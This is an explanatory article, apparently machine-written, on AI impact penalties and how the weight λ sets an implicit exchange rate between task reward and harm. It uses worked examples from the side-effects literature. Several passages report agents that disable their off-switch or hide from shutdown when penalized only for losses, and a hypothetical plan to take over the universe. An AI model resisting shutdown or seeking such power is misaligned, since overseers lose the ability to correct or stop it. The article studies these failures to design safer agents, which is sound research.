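# The weight on an AI impact penalty as an implicit exchange rate between task reward and harm

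## How an impact penalty enters an agent's objective

An impact penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score the more the agent changes its surroundings. Designers multiply the penalty by a coefficient, λ, and subtract the result from the task reward, which is the agent's score for doing its job. They use the penalty to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent causes that are not part of the task. A side effect can be good, neutral or bad for the people it affects, and only a bad one counts as harm. The value of λ sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid one more unit of measured impact, so it acts as an exchange rate between the two, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose.

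*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the usual example of a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and an intact vase adds nothing to its reward. An agent whose reward covers only one aspect of the room is indifferent to everything else in it, and may cause a great deal of disruption for a tiny gain at its task.

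Giving the robot negative reward for breaking the vase protects only the vase. The robot could also short out a socket, scratch the furniture or bump into somebody, and the designer would have to anticipate each of these. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments for such problems, calls listing all these constraints labor-intensive and brittle. The list also grows with the agent's abilities. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) start from the goal of curing a person's cancer, which a powerful system could achieve by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. So the designer adds a clause against killing, then one against imprisoning people, then others about happiness and perceived liberty, with no natural place to stop.

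An impact penalty is meant to cover the whole list with one general term. There is some reason to expect this to help. Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects are probably negative on average, since the present state of the world may reflect what people prefer and a disruption moves away from it. But they grant that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

### States, actions and Q-values

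Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act in ways that earn reward. A *state* describes the world at a given moment, including where the robot and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. At each time step the agent takes an *action*, the world moves to a new state (perhaps with some randomness), and the agent receives a reward. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions.

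Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that is three steps away is worth 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29, now. The discounted sum of all future rewards is the *return*. The *Q-value* of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that has learned its Q-values takes the action with the highest one. In the room with the vase, walking straight ahead has a slightly higher Q-value than going round, because going round delays the reward by a step or two, so the agent walks straight ahead.

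Impact penalties also need an action that does nothing. Researchers call it the no-op and often write it ∅.

### The general form

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, put most of the proposals in the literature into one formula. In slightly simplified notation:

R(s) = R_task(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, and R_task is the reward the designer specified. The baseline b is the state that s is compared with, and the deviation measure d turns the difference between them into a number. The coefficient λ is zero or positive, and when it is zero the agent is an ordinary reward maximizer.

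*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. An agent can reach its destination without breaking the vase by taking slightly longer, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however large its reward. With a penalty and a suitable λ, the agent makes the omelette because the reward outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but it avoids the vase because the few steps saved by walking through it do not outweigh the penalty. The penalty does not mark the eggs as intended or the vase as unintended, so the agent treats them differently only because breaking the eggs earns a lot of task reward for its impact and breaking the vase earns very little.

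The form is older than the survey by Lindner and colleagues. In a manuscript dated 2015 and posted in 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the agent's utility as U = u − μR, where u is the active goal, R is the penalty and μ corresponds to λ. Their suggestions for R were abstract. One was to compare billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, with the AI switched on and with it off. In June 2018 Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure that a program could compute exactly in small test worlds. Later that year, Alexander Turner's post *Towards a New Impact Measure* introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP). *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) recast AUP for standard reinforcement learning, and in 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli extended it to more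 complex environments.

Objectives of this form are still in use. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an action's utility as its outcome minus β times a harm rate, measured relative to a reference action, and says β can be interpreted as a risk-aversion factor. This penalty is closely related to the impact penalties above, but it applies to harm rather than to change in general.

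Anyone who builds an impact penalty therefore has three things to choose: the baseline, the deviation measure and the coefficient.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It fails when something other than the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalized against this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone and scored 0.8 out of 1 on this test. Agents that combined a starting-state baseline with either of the two more refined deviation measures scored 0.

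The *inaction baseline* avoids this. It is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. Armstrong and Levinstein took this to mean that the AI was never turned on; Krakovna and colleagues used a policy of endless no-ops. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. But the inaction baseline has a different problem, called offsetting. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will smash at the end, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase smashes in the inaction baseline, so after collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

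The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the agent's current state. The agent receives the penalty for lifting the vase only once, when it lifts it, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue afterwards. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline for both these reasons.

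The stepwise baseline still has problems. Suppose an agent opens the front door on its way to the shops, and the wind will later knock over a vase indoors unless the agent shuts the door behind it. People would want it to shut the door, but Lindner and colleagues point out that the stepwise baseline gives no credit for doing so, because the agent was already penalized for the vase when it opened the door. The baseline can also fail when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where a no-op at any moment leads to a crash. Because the agent's actions are compared with a crash, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

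*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the side-effects literature uses a baseline as a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behavior. The baseline is not a standard of good performance, because the agent is supposed to do better than inaction at its task while leaving most other things roughly as inaction would have left them.

### Relative reachability

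Relative reachability penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to get to. The function reach(x, y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In a deterministic world, it equals a discount factor raised to the number of steps on the shortest route, or zero if there is no route. If the discount factor is 1, reach(x, y) is 1 when the agent can get from x to y and 0 when it can't.

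An earlier idea was to penalize only the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues objected that the penalty then hits its maximum with the first irreversible act, so that breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Their measure looks at every state instead:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. For each x, the formula measures how much less reachable x is from the actual state than from the baseline. It counts gains in reachability as zero, so they cannot cancel losses.

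Suppose a room contains two vases that can't be mended, and its state depends only on which vases are broken. There are four possible states: both whole, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. If the agent does nothing, all four remain reachable. If it breaks the left vase, two become permanently unreachable, so the deviation is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, three become unreachable and the deviation is 0.75. The older measure gives 1 in both cases. Relative reachability therefore penalizes breaking two vases more than breaking one, but not twice as much.

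### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces states with goals. *Attainable utility* is how well the agent could do at a given goal from its present situation if it acted optimally. *Towards a New Impact Measure* illustrates this with money. Attainable utility corresponds to the additional dollars a person could get within a year by acting optimally, not the dollars the person already has.

The designer supplies a set of *auxiliary reward functions*, goals that the agent does not pursue but whose attainability it keeps track of. Each has its own Q-values. In *Conservative Agency* the penalty for action a in state s is

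penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

with one term for each auxiliary goal i. The published method then divides this sum by a scaling term, so that the penalty does not depend on the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals: a clean floor, stacked pallets and a quick route to the far door. If it does nothing this step, the best returns it could get on them are 10, 8 and 5. If it shoves a paint bucket out of its way, the floor becomes harder to keep clean and the door becomes quicker to reach, so the best returns become 4, 8 and 6. The penalty is the sum of the absolute changes, 6 + 0 + 1 = 7.

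The improvement at the door adds to the penalty just as the damage to the floor does. Turner and colleagues concede that this seems confusing at first, but they penalize gains to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that expects people to switch it off could raise its attainable utility on almost every goal by hiding from them, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support this reasoning, at least for the inaction baseline. In a small test world, agents penalized only for decreases disabled their off-switch, while agents penalized for changes in both directions left it alone.

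Comparing one action with one no-op can still miss delayed effects. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996, so staying on forever has a value of 250. The agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second and obtain a value of 249. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250. Turner and colleagues address this by using a model of the environment to simulate several no-ops after each option, then comparing the final results. The version of AUP without such a model failed their off-switch test.

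Surprisingly, Turner and colleagues generated AUP's auxiliary goals at random, and in one of their small environments five were enough to prevent the side effect. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal goes along with the ability to achieve many others. For example, a broken machine interferes with many plans, quite possibly including what the designers actually wanted.

Krakovna and colleagues show that AUP and relative reachability both add up differences in value between the actual state and the baseline. If AUP has one auxiliary goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for reaching it, and counts only losses, then under certain conditions it becomes relative reachability.

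### The hope for a value-agnostic measure

Neither formula includes anything about vases, sushi or what people like, and this was deliberate. In September 2018 Turner listed properties that a good impact measure should have, and one was that it be *value-agnostic*, meaning that it should use no information about what people care about. Turner took the contrasting term from *Value-laden*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanations about AI alignment. A category is value-laden if an agent could not reliably pick out its members without knowing a lot about human goals. In the entry's example, a cancer drug might raise one of the patient's hormone levels by 5 percent, which probably matters little, or it might raise serotonin by 5 percent and change the patient's emotional state, which matters a good deal. Biology alone is not enough to tell which change is important. The entry suggests that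 "any impact" may be a much simpler category to specify than "important impact", even though it includes many things nobody minds.

A value-agnostic impact penalty was attractive because it would not depend on teaching a machine what people value. If engineers could do that reliably, they would hardly need a penalty. The penalty is meant for cases where they try and fail, and Turner argues in *Reframing Impact* that a safeguard is pointless if it fails whenever the main approach does. *Towards a New Impact Measure* marks attainable utility preservation (AUP) as meeting the value-agnostic requirement. Turner later withdrew this way of grading measures and pointed readers to *Reframing Impact* instead. Others doubt that the requirement can be met at all. Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency* that measuring impact already requires some view of what is relevant to humans.

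Even a deviation measure that meets this requirement does not include λ, the weight on the penalty. Under the same 2018 list, a measure should trade off impact against the agent's goal in a principled, continuous way, which requires an exchange rate. Lindner and colleagues explain that if λ is too small, the penalty may not prevent the side effects, and if it is too large, the agent cannot have the effects its task requires.

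Judgments about side effects can easily enter through the choice of the coefficient λ, as the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues show. For each penalty and each test world, they tried eight values of λ, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best average performance. The performance score, which the agent never observed, represented the designer's true preferences, including whether the vase survived and whether the customer got the sushi. This is reasonable for a proof of concept in a toy world, but it means that λ was chosen using full information about what people wanted, none of which the deviation measures used. Nobody has such a score outside a toy world, so it is unclear who or what would choose λ there, and whether they could do so without first deciding how much side effects matter.

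## Why the coefficient acts as an exchange rate

Whoever sets λ decides what the agent will do whenever it could earn more task reward by causing more impact. A little algebra shows what that decision amounts to. Every plan has two totals: the task reward it earns from start to finish and the impact it causes along the way, both discounted as usual. The agent subtracts λ times the impact at every step, so for the plan as a whole

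score = task reward − λ × impact

### The break-even coefficient

Suppose the agent is choosing between plans A and B, and B has the greater impact. Write r for a plan's task reward and I for its impact. The agent prefers B when

r_B − λ·I_B > r_A − λ·I_A

which rearranges to

r_B − r_A > λ · (I_B − I_A)

The left side is the extra task reward from choosing B, and the right side is the extra impact multiplied by λ. With λ = 3, the agent will cause two extra units of impact only if doing so earns it more than six extra units of task reward. The same rate applies to every choice the agent makes, including choices the designer never considered.

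Dividing the difference in reward by the difference in impact gives the *break-even coefficient*, the value of λ at which the two plans score the same:

λ* = (r_B − r_A) / (I_B − I_A)

The agent prefers B when λ is below λ* and A when λ is above it. If B earns no more task reward than A, λ* is zero or negative, so the agent prefers A at every positive λ.

*IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) gives an example with two actions. Its penalty measures how far an action's outcomes are from the ones a designer prefers, rather than impact, but it is also multiplied by a coefficient and subtracted from the reward. The agent chooses between an action with no reward and no penalty and one with a reward of 1 and a penalty of log 4, or about 1.39. The two actions break even when the coefficient is 1/1.39, or about 0.72. Raising the coefficient from just below that value to just above it drops the agent's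 reward from 1 to 0.

People in the neighboring field of constrained reinforcement learning already call λ a price. There, the designer sets a budget for some cost, and the training algorithm adjusts λ until the agent stays within budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls λ a "learned price of constraint violation", which rises when the agent is over budget and can fall when the agent becomes cautious. With an ordinary impact penalty, the designer instead fixes λ, and the agent works out how much impact is worth causing at that exchange rate.

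### A worked example with four plans

Suppose the robot that has to move a box across a room can choose among four plans, with invented numbers for task reward and impact. Doing nothing earns no reward and has no impact. A careful route earns a reward of 8 with an impact of 1. A shortcut that breaks a vase earns 10 with an impact of 3. A catastrophic plan earns 30 through enormous disruption, with an impact of 43. The table gives each plan's score at four values of λ, with the highest in bold.

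| Plan | Task reward | Impact | λ = 10 | λ = 4 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful route | 8 | 1 | −2 | **4** | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 3 | −20 | −2 | **7.6** | 9.1 |
| Catastrophe | 30 | 43 | −400 | −142 | −4.4 | **17.1** |

The best plan changes at the break-even coefficient, λ*, between each pair of neighboring plans. Going from inaction to the careful route adds 8 units of reward and 1 unit of impact, so λ* = 8. Going from the careful route to the shortcut adds 2 units of reward and 2 units of impact, so λ* = 1. Going from the shortcut to the catastrophe adds 20 units of reward and 40 units of impact, so λ* = 0.5. The robot therefore does nothing when λ is above 8, takes the careful route when λ is between 1 and 8, takes the shortcut and breaks the vase when λ is between 0.5 and 1, and chooses the catastrophe when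 λ is below 0.5.

A test with these four plans cannot distinguish λ = 2 from λ = 7, because the robot takes the careful route either way. But suppose the robot discovers a plan that earns 14 with an impact of 2, which is 6 more units of reward than the careful route for 1 more unit of impact. The robot takes the new plan if λ = 2 but not if λ = 7. The designer made that choice in advance by setting λ, probably without knowing that the plan existed.

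The rate also applies to risks if the agent maximizes expected reward minus λ times expected impact. A hurried version of the careful route might earn 9 instead of 8. Its impact is usually 1, but there is a 1 percent chance of an accident with an impact of 43, the same as the catastrophe. The expected impact is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 43 = 1.42. With λ = 2, the hurried route scores 9 − 2.84 = 6.16 and the careful route scores 6, so the robot hurries. The robot would never choose the catastrophe outright, because it scores −56 at this λ, but it accepts a 1 percent chance of the same impact for one more unit of task reward.

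As λ falls past 0.5, the impact of the robot's chosen plan jumps from 3 to 43. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) describes this behavior in agents that weigh several objectives, where an infinitesimal change in linear weights can switch the agent to a different solution.

Adding a plan between the two doesn't necessarily make the jump more gradual. Suppose the robot could also earn 20 with an impact of 25, which is much worse than breaking a vase but much better than the catastrophe. This plan's break-even coefficient against the shortcut is 10/22, or about 0.45, but by the time λ has fallen that far, the robot already prefers the catastrophe to both. The robot doesn't pick the intermediate plan at any λ, so a designer who gradually lowered λ would never see it as a warning.

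Naiff and Goel compare the trade-off between value and impact to an investor's trade-off between return and risk. They suggest that an agent should perhaps avoid any action off the efficient frontier. An action is off the frontier if some alternative has more value and no more impact, or less impact and no less value. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) uses the term *convex coverage set* for the options that are best under at least one linear weighting. On a graph of reward against impact, these are the points that a string would touch if stretched over the top of all the options. The intermediate plan is on the efficient frontier but slightly below the string, so the robot never chooses it.

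### From impact to harm

The coefficient converts impact into task reward. What people mind is harm, and harm enters the calculation only through the impact measure. The rate between task reward and harm is therefore a product of two conversions:

reward per unit of harm = (reward per unit of impact) × (impact per unit of harm)

The designer sets the first factor, λ, explicitly. The second factor depends on the baseline and the deviation measure, and usually nobody writes it down.

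Suppose the broken vase accounts for both of the extra units of impact on the robot's shortcut. The robot will then break the vase for anything more than 2λ of task reward. If a different measure gave the same vase 3 units, the robot would need more than 3λ, and with λ = 0.8 it would go back to the careful route. Changing the impact measure would therefore change the exchange rate between reward and vases, even with λ fixed.

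Compared with the careful route, the shortcut adds 2 units of impact and the catastrophe adds 42. The robot will therefore give up as much task reward to avoid the catastrophe as it would to avoid breaking 21 vases, and few people would agree with that tradeoff. Raising λ increases both penalties by the same factor, so the catastrophe still counts the same as 21 broken vases.

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant. It earns reward in proportion to how much it produces, minus a penalty of λ for each kilogram of waste it releases. Some possible waste products are harmless, such as oxygen, and others are toxic. To use invented numbers, suppose a kilogram of one waste does 5 units of harm, a kilogram of another does 0.1, and λ is 2 units of reward per kilogram. The agent will cause a unit of harm with the first waste for just over 0.4 units of reward,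 because that takes only a fifth of a kilogram. With the second waste, it needs more than 20 units of reward, because causing the same harm takes 10 kilograms. Lindner and colleagues conclude that tuning λ is not a satisfactory solution here, because the plant stops operating if λ is high and may release toxic waste otherwise. The exchange rate between reward and harm depends as much on how the impact measure weighs different kinds of side effect as on λ.

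### Why later trades are worse

*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, by Alexander Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2020), shows how to extend the rule for two plans to any finite list of them. The post is about Frank, a capable AI whose job is to fetch the pinkest object he can find. Pinkness stands for task reward, which the post calls utility, and distance stands for impact. Some of the pinkest objects are dangerous, and the hope is that a good impact measure puts those far away.

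In TurnTrout's post, Frank maximizes utility minus impact divided by a number R, which TurnTrout describes as an exchange rate between impact and utility. The weight on the impact penalty is therefore λ = 1/R, and Frank becomes more daring as R increases. In terms of λ, the post's *domination criterion* is the break-even rule that a plan with more utility and more impact than another becomes strictly preferable once λ falls below the ratio of the extra utility to the extra impact.

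When λ is high enough, the agent chooses the plan with the least impact, or the one with the most task reward if several tie. The λ required can be enormous. For example, a plan that earns nothing and has an impact of 0.99 beats a plan that earns a billion and has an impact of 1 only when λ is above 100 billion. When λ is low enough, the agent chooses the plan with the most task reward.

In between, each plan is best over at most one continuous range of λ. To see why, suppose the careful route were best at λ = 5, lost to another plan at λ = 3, and were best again at λ = 1. If the other plan has more impact, lowering λ helps it, so it would still be ahead at λ = 1. If it has less impact, raising λ helps it, so it would also be ahead at λ = 5. If the two have equal impact, λ doesn't affect which is better. Lowering λ therefore moves the agent through the plans in order of increasing impact,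 without returning to an earlier one.

TurnTrout uses odd jobs to illustrate the rates at which this happens. Mowing a lawn pays 20 dollars and takes an hour, a newspaper route pays 45 dollars and takes four hours, and tending a garden pays 15 dollars and takes an hour. Money corresponds to task reward and time to impact, so λ is the dollar value of an hour of the person's time. The garden is never the best choice at any λ, because mowing pays more for the same hour.

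Mowing pays 20 dollars for one hour, and the newspaper route pays 45 dollars for four. Choosing the newspapers over mowing earns an extra 25 dollars for an extra three hours, so it is worthwhile only if the person values their time at less than 25/3, or about 8.33, dollars an hour. If their time is worth 10 dollars an hour, mowing leaves them with a net gain of 10 dollars and the newspapers with 5. If it is worth 8 dollars an hour, mowing leaves them with 12 dollars and the newspapers with 13. The newspaper route's average pay of 45/4, or 11.25, dollars an hour is the wrong threshold because it ignores the mowing they give up. If their time is worth exactly that much, the newspapers leave them with a net gain of zero, while mowing leaves them with 20 − 11.25 = 8.75 dollars.

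The average of 11.25 dollars an hour combines one hour at 20 dollars with three hours at 8.33. Since the first hour pays more than the average, the other three must pay less. TurnTrout proves that this always happens. As λ falls, the agent takes the best available trade first. It then compares any plan with still more reward and impact to its current plan, and that plan adds less reward per unit of added impact than it did relative to the original plan.

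The shortcut gives some protection against the catastrophe. If the robot's only alternative were doing nothing, it would choose the catastrophe at any λ below 30/43, or about 0.70. With the shortcut available, λ has to fall below 0.5 before the catastrophe wins. At λ = 0.6, for example, the catastrophe scores 4.2, compared with 0 for doing nothing, 7.4 for the careful route and 8.2 for the shortcut. If something blocked both of those routes, the robot would choose the catastrophe at the same λ. So a coefficient may be safe only while the agent has a decent ordinary way to do its job.

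Health economists do this calculation routinely, with money in place of impact and health in place of task reward. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, which compares ways of preventing blood clots after hip and knee replacements in England, ranks the options by cost and rules out any that another option beats on both cost and effect, or that a combination of two others would beat. The robot's intermediate plan would fail that last test. *Cost-effectiveness simulation and analysis of colorectal cancer screening in Hong Kong* compares each strategy left after such exclusions with the next less effective one, just as the newspaper route is compared with mowing. It accepts the extra cost if it is less than 50,000 US dollars per unit of health gained. That figure is a judgment about what health is worth, and people can dispute it because it is stated openly.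 A λ that an engineer set by trial and error implies a similar figure, but somebody has to work it out before anyone can object to it.

For a short list of plans, it is easy to work out which is best at each value of λ. TurnTrout's procedure starts with the best of the lowest-impact plans, finds the plan that overtakes it soonest as λ falls, moves to that one, and repeats. But a realistic agent has too many possible plans to list, so TurnTrout also looks for guarantees that need only a few estimates about the plans. These guarantees matter most for designers who start with a strict penalty and relax it.

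### The units of task reward

If the designer of an ordinary reinforcement learner doubles every reward, the best policy stays the same. Once there is an impact penalty, doubling the task reward without changing the penalty can change the best policy, because the penalty becomes half as strong relative to the reward.

With doubled rewards, the robot's plans earn 0, 16, 20 and 60, and the break-even coefficients double to 16, 2 and 1. A robot with λ = 0.8 previously took the shortcut and broke the vase. Now the shortcut scores 17.6 and the catastrophe 25.6, so the robot chooses the catastrophe. Its choice changed because the reward is measured in different units, even though nobody's views about vases or catastrophes have changed.

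Turner and colleagues prove for AUP that multiplying the task reward by a positive number c, and perhaps adding a constant, leaves the optimal policy unchanged if λ is also multiplied by c. The new objective is c times the old one plus a constant, and neither change affects which policy is best. AUP's scaling term deals only with the auxiliary rewards, so the designer has to adjust λ when the units of the task reward change.

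The units of impact matter in the same way. If the chemical plant's designers record waste in grams instead of kilograms, they must divide λ by 1,000 to get the same behavior. Lindner and colleagues observe that λ generally has to do this unit conversion as well as set the trade-off. The value of λ alone therefore gives little information. Turner and colleagues ran AUP with λ = 0.67 and relative reachability with λ = 0.2, but these values don't show which agent had the more lenient setting, because the two penalties measure different things on different scales. Wu and colleagues likewise note that setting their own coefficient to 1 doesn't put reward and penalty in any natural balance.

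One way to choose λ is to make the two terms about the same size. *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence via Differentiable Internal Alignment Embeddings* (2025) recommends a version of this for a penalty on harm. If the harm term is typically about 10 and the task reward about 1, it suggests a λ of about 0.1, so that a typical amount of harm cancels a typical reward. This adjusts for the units in which harm is measured, but it also lowers the penalty on each unit of harm in settings where harm is common. If the typical harm in some setting were ten times greater in the same units, the rule would give a λ of 0.01, and the agent would accept ten times as much harm for the same reward. The paper also advises using a higher λ where safety is critical or the harm is irreversible, and someone has to judge how much higher.

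Constrained reinforcement learning has the same problem with units. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduced a method whose tuning does not depend on the relative numerical scales of reward and cost. The algorithm adjusts λ to satisfy a constraint, so the designer still has to decide how much cost to allow.

### Putting a ceiling on task reward

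So far nothing limits how much task reward a plan can earn. This is a weakness because, however large λ is, enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact. Armstrong and Levinstein noticed this when they proposed their penalty. They recommended leaving the penalty unbounded and giving the task reward an upper bound that the AI can get close to without too much difficulty.

Suppose no plan can earn a reward above B. A plan with impact I then scores at most B − λI, which is negative whenever I is greater than B/λ. Doing nothing scores zero, so the agent never accepts an impact above B/λ. With B = 10 and λ = 0.5, this limit is 20.

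The second half of the recommendation, that the agent should easily be able to get close to the maximum, tightens the limit. If the robot can earn 8 by the careful route and the bound is 10, no other plan can offer more than 2 extra units of reward. With λ = 0.5, those 2 units justify at most 4 more units of impact. If the careful route earned 9.9, the remaining 0.1 would justify at most 0.2. The same reasoning limits how much impact the agent will accept to make success more certain. Raising its chance of earning the full 10 from 99 percent to 99.9 percent adds 0.09 units of expected reward, which justifies at most 0.18 units of impact.

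In the four-plan example, a bound of 12 would reduce the catastrophe's reward from 30 to 12. The catastrophe would then offer only 2 more units of reward than the shortcut for 40 more units of impact, so the robot would choose it only if λ were below 0.05, instead of 0.5. With a bound of 10, the catastrophe would earn no more reward than the shortcut, so the robot would not choose it at any positive λ.

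It is the total that needs the bound. Many reinforcement learners earn reward at every step, and a bound on each step's reward can still allow a very large total. Wu and colleagues prove that if the reward at each step is between −R_max and R_max, the agent's total discounted penalty, before the coefficient multiplies it, exceeds the smallest achievable total by at most

2·R_max / (λ(1 − γ))

For an impact penalty with the stepwise inaction baseline, the smallest achievable total is zero, since the agent can always do nothing. The formula then gives a limit on total impact. With R_max = 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.996 (the discount factor in the off-switch example), the limit is 500, more than eleven times the impact of the robot's catastrophe. A bound on each step provides less protection as the agent gives more weight to distant rewards.

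In the comments on TurnTrout's post, Donald Hobson imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would probably involve taking over the universe. He argued that a fixed constraint on impact would be better than a scaling factor. TurnTrout replied that utility is bounded between 0 and 1. With that bound, any λ above 10⁻⁵⁰ makes the plan worse than doing nothing.

Whether this answers Hobson depends on how the designer gets the utilities into that range. If the designer divides the robot's four rewards by 30, the catastrophe earns 1 and the careful route earns about 0.27. Every break-even coefficient becomes 30 times smaller, but the ratios between them stay the same, so the catastrophe is no easier to rule out. A cap would reduce the catastrophe's reward without changing the careful route's. But to set the cap, the designer has to decide how well the robot must do its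 job before further improvement no longer justifies any impact.

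## How the impact measure weighs one side effect against another

The weight λ multiplies the whole impact measure, so it cannot change how the measure weighs one side effect against another. If the measure gives a flooded kitchen three times the impact of a broken vase, a designer who thinks the flood is thirty times as bad has to change the measure to correct the ratio.

### The weights in the formula

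Lindner and colleagues give relative reachability and AUP a common form, which Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

d(s, b) = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

The sum runs over a list of items, where Vₓ(s) is the value of item x in the agent's actual state and Vₓ(b) is its value in the baseline. The function f turns the difference into a contribution to the penalty, and wₓ is the weight on that contribution. If f leaves losses unchanged, an agent that causes a one-unit loss on item x incurs a penalty of λ·wₓ. The ratio of the penalties for one-unit losses on items x and y is therefore wₓ/w_y, which doesn't depend on λ.

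In relative reachability, the items are the possible states of the world, each with a weight of 1/|S|, and f ignores gains. In AUP, the items are the auxiliary goals, also weighted equally, and f takes the absolute value of the change. Turner and colleagues also divide the whole sum by a scaling term, which doesn't change the goals' relative weights.

Even when all auxiliary goals have equal weight, the penalty depends on which goals the designer includes and what units their rewards are in. When the factory robot shoved the paint bucket aside, the clean floor contributed 6 to its penalty and the route to the door contributed 1. If the designer doubles the reward for a clean floor, the contributions become 12 and 1. Adding another auxiliary goal that also depends on a clean floor would have much the same effect.

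### Objects with many states

Relative reachability also weighs side effects against one another, even though it has no list of goals, because its penalty depends on how many states each object has. Suppose a room contains a lamp with nine brightness settings and a vase, and nobody can mend either one. The lamp has ten states (nine settings and broken) and the vase has two (whole and broken), so the room has 20. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all 20.

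Breaking the lamp leaves 2 of the 20 states reachable, one with the vase whole and one with it broken. The robot has lost the other 18, so the deviation is 0.9. Breaking the vase leaves the lamp's 10 states reachable, so the deviation is 0.5. The penalty for breaking the lamp is therefore 1.8 times the penalty for breaking the vase, regardless of how much the owner values each object.

Suppose the vase is an heirloom and the lamp came from a supermarket. The owner would accept losing the lamp for 1 unit of task reward, but the vase only for 10. To give the vase a penalty of 10, the designer needs λ = 20, but then the robot will sacrifice up to 18 units of task reward to save the lamp. Lowering λ to 1.11 gives the lamp a penalty of 1, but then the robot will break the vase for anything more than 0.56 units of task reward.

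The designer could describe the same room differently. The table shows the deviation from breaking each object under three descriptions.

| Description of the room | Break the lamp | Break the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp has nine settings or is broken; vase is whole or broken | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Lamp works or is broken; vase is whole or broken | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lamp works or is broken; vase stands in one of nine places or is broken | 0.5 | 0.9 |

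The room is the same in every row. Only the amount of detail the designer recorded about each object differs, and that changes the exchange rate between lamps and vases.

An impact measure that recorded everything would count trivial differences, such as whether the atoms that make up the US president are slightly to the left of where they would have been. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that anything an AI does rearranges particles, and the differences compound over time. They propose coarse-graining, which treats two worlds as the same if they agree on a list of chosen variables. Someone has to choose these variables carefully. The list can't include the AI's own electricity use, which would reveal that the AI was on, but it could include the electricity use of the whole county.

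Lindner and colleagues agree that too much detail is counterproductive. An agent that forecasts demand for an online shop, for example, may do better with broad totals than with a separate model of every customer. But they add that an advanced system might benefit from changing its description of the world, and its designers would then lose control over the level of detail.

A coarse description can also badly distort the relative weights of side effects. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that tracks large objects such as planets. The AI works out that its actions have pushed the Earth slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If it measures impact by displaced mass, killing every human is trivial by comparison.

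Outside small test worlds, an agent doesn't have a complete description of its environment. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because they work in open-ended environments they cannot fully observe.

A wrong weight doesn't always change what the agent does. If the robot can walk around both the lamp and the vase with almost no loss of task reward, it will do so under all three descriptions at any reasonable λ. *All's Well That Ends Well*, which studies penalties based on a distance between states, proves conditions under which a misspecified penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, and gives bounds on the error. The weights matter when the agent has to choose between two kinds of damage, or when avoiding damage means giving up a lot of task reward.

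### Toxic and harmless waste

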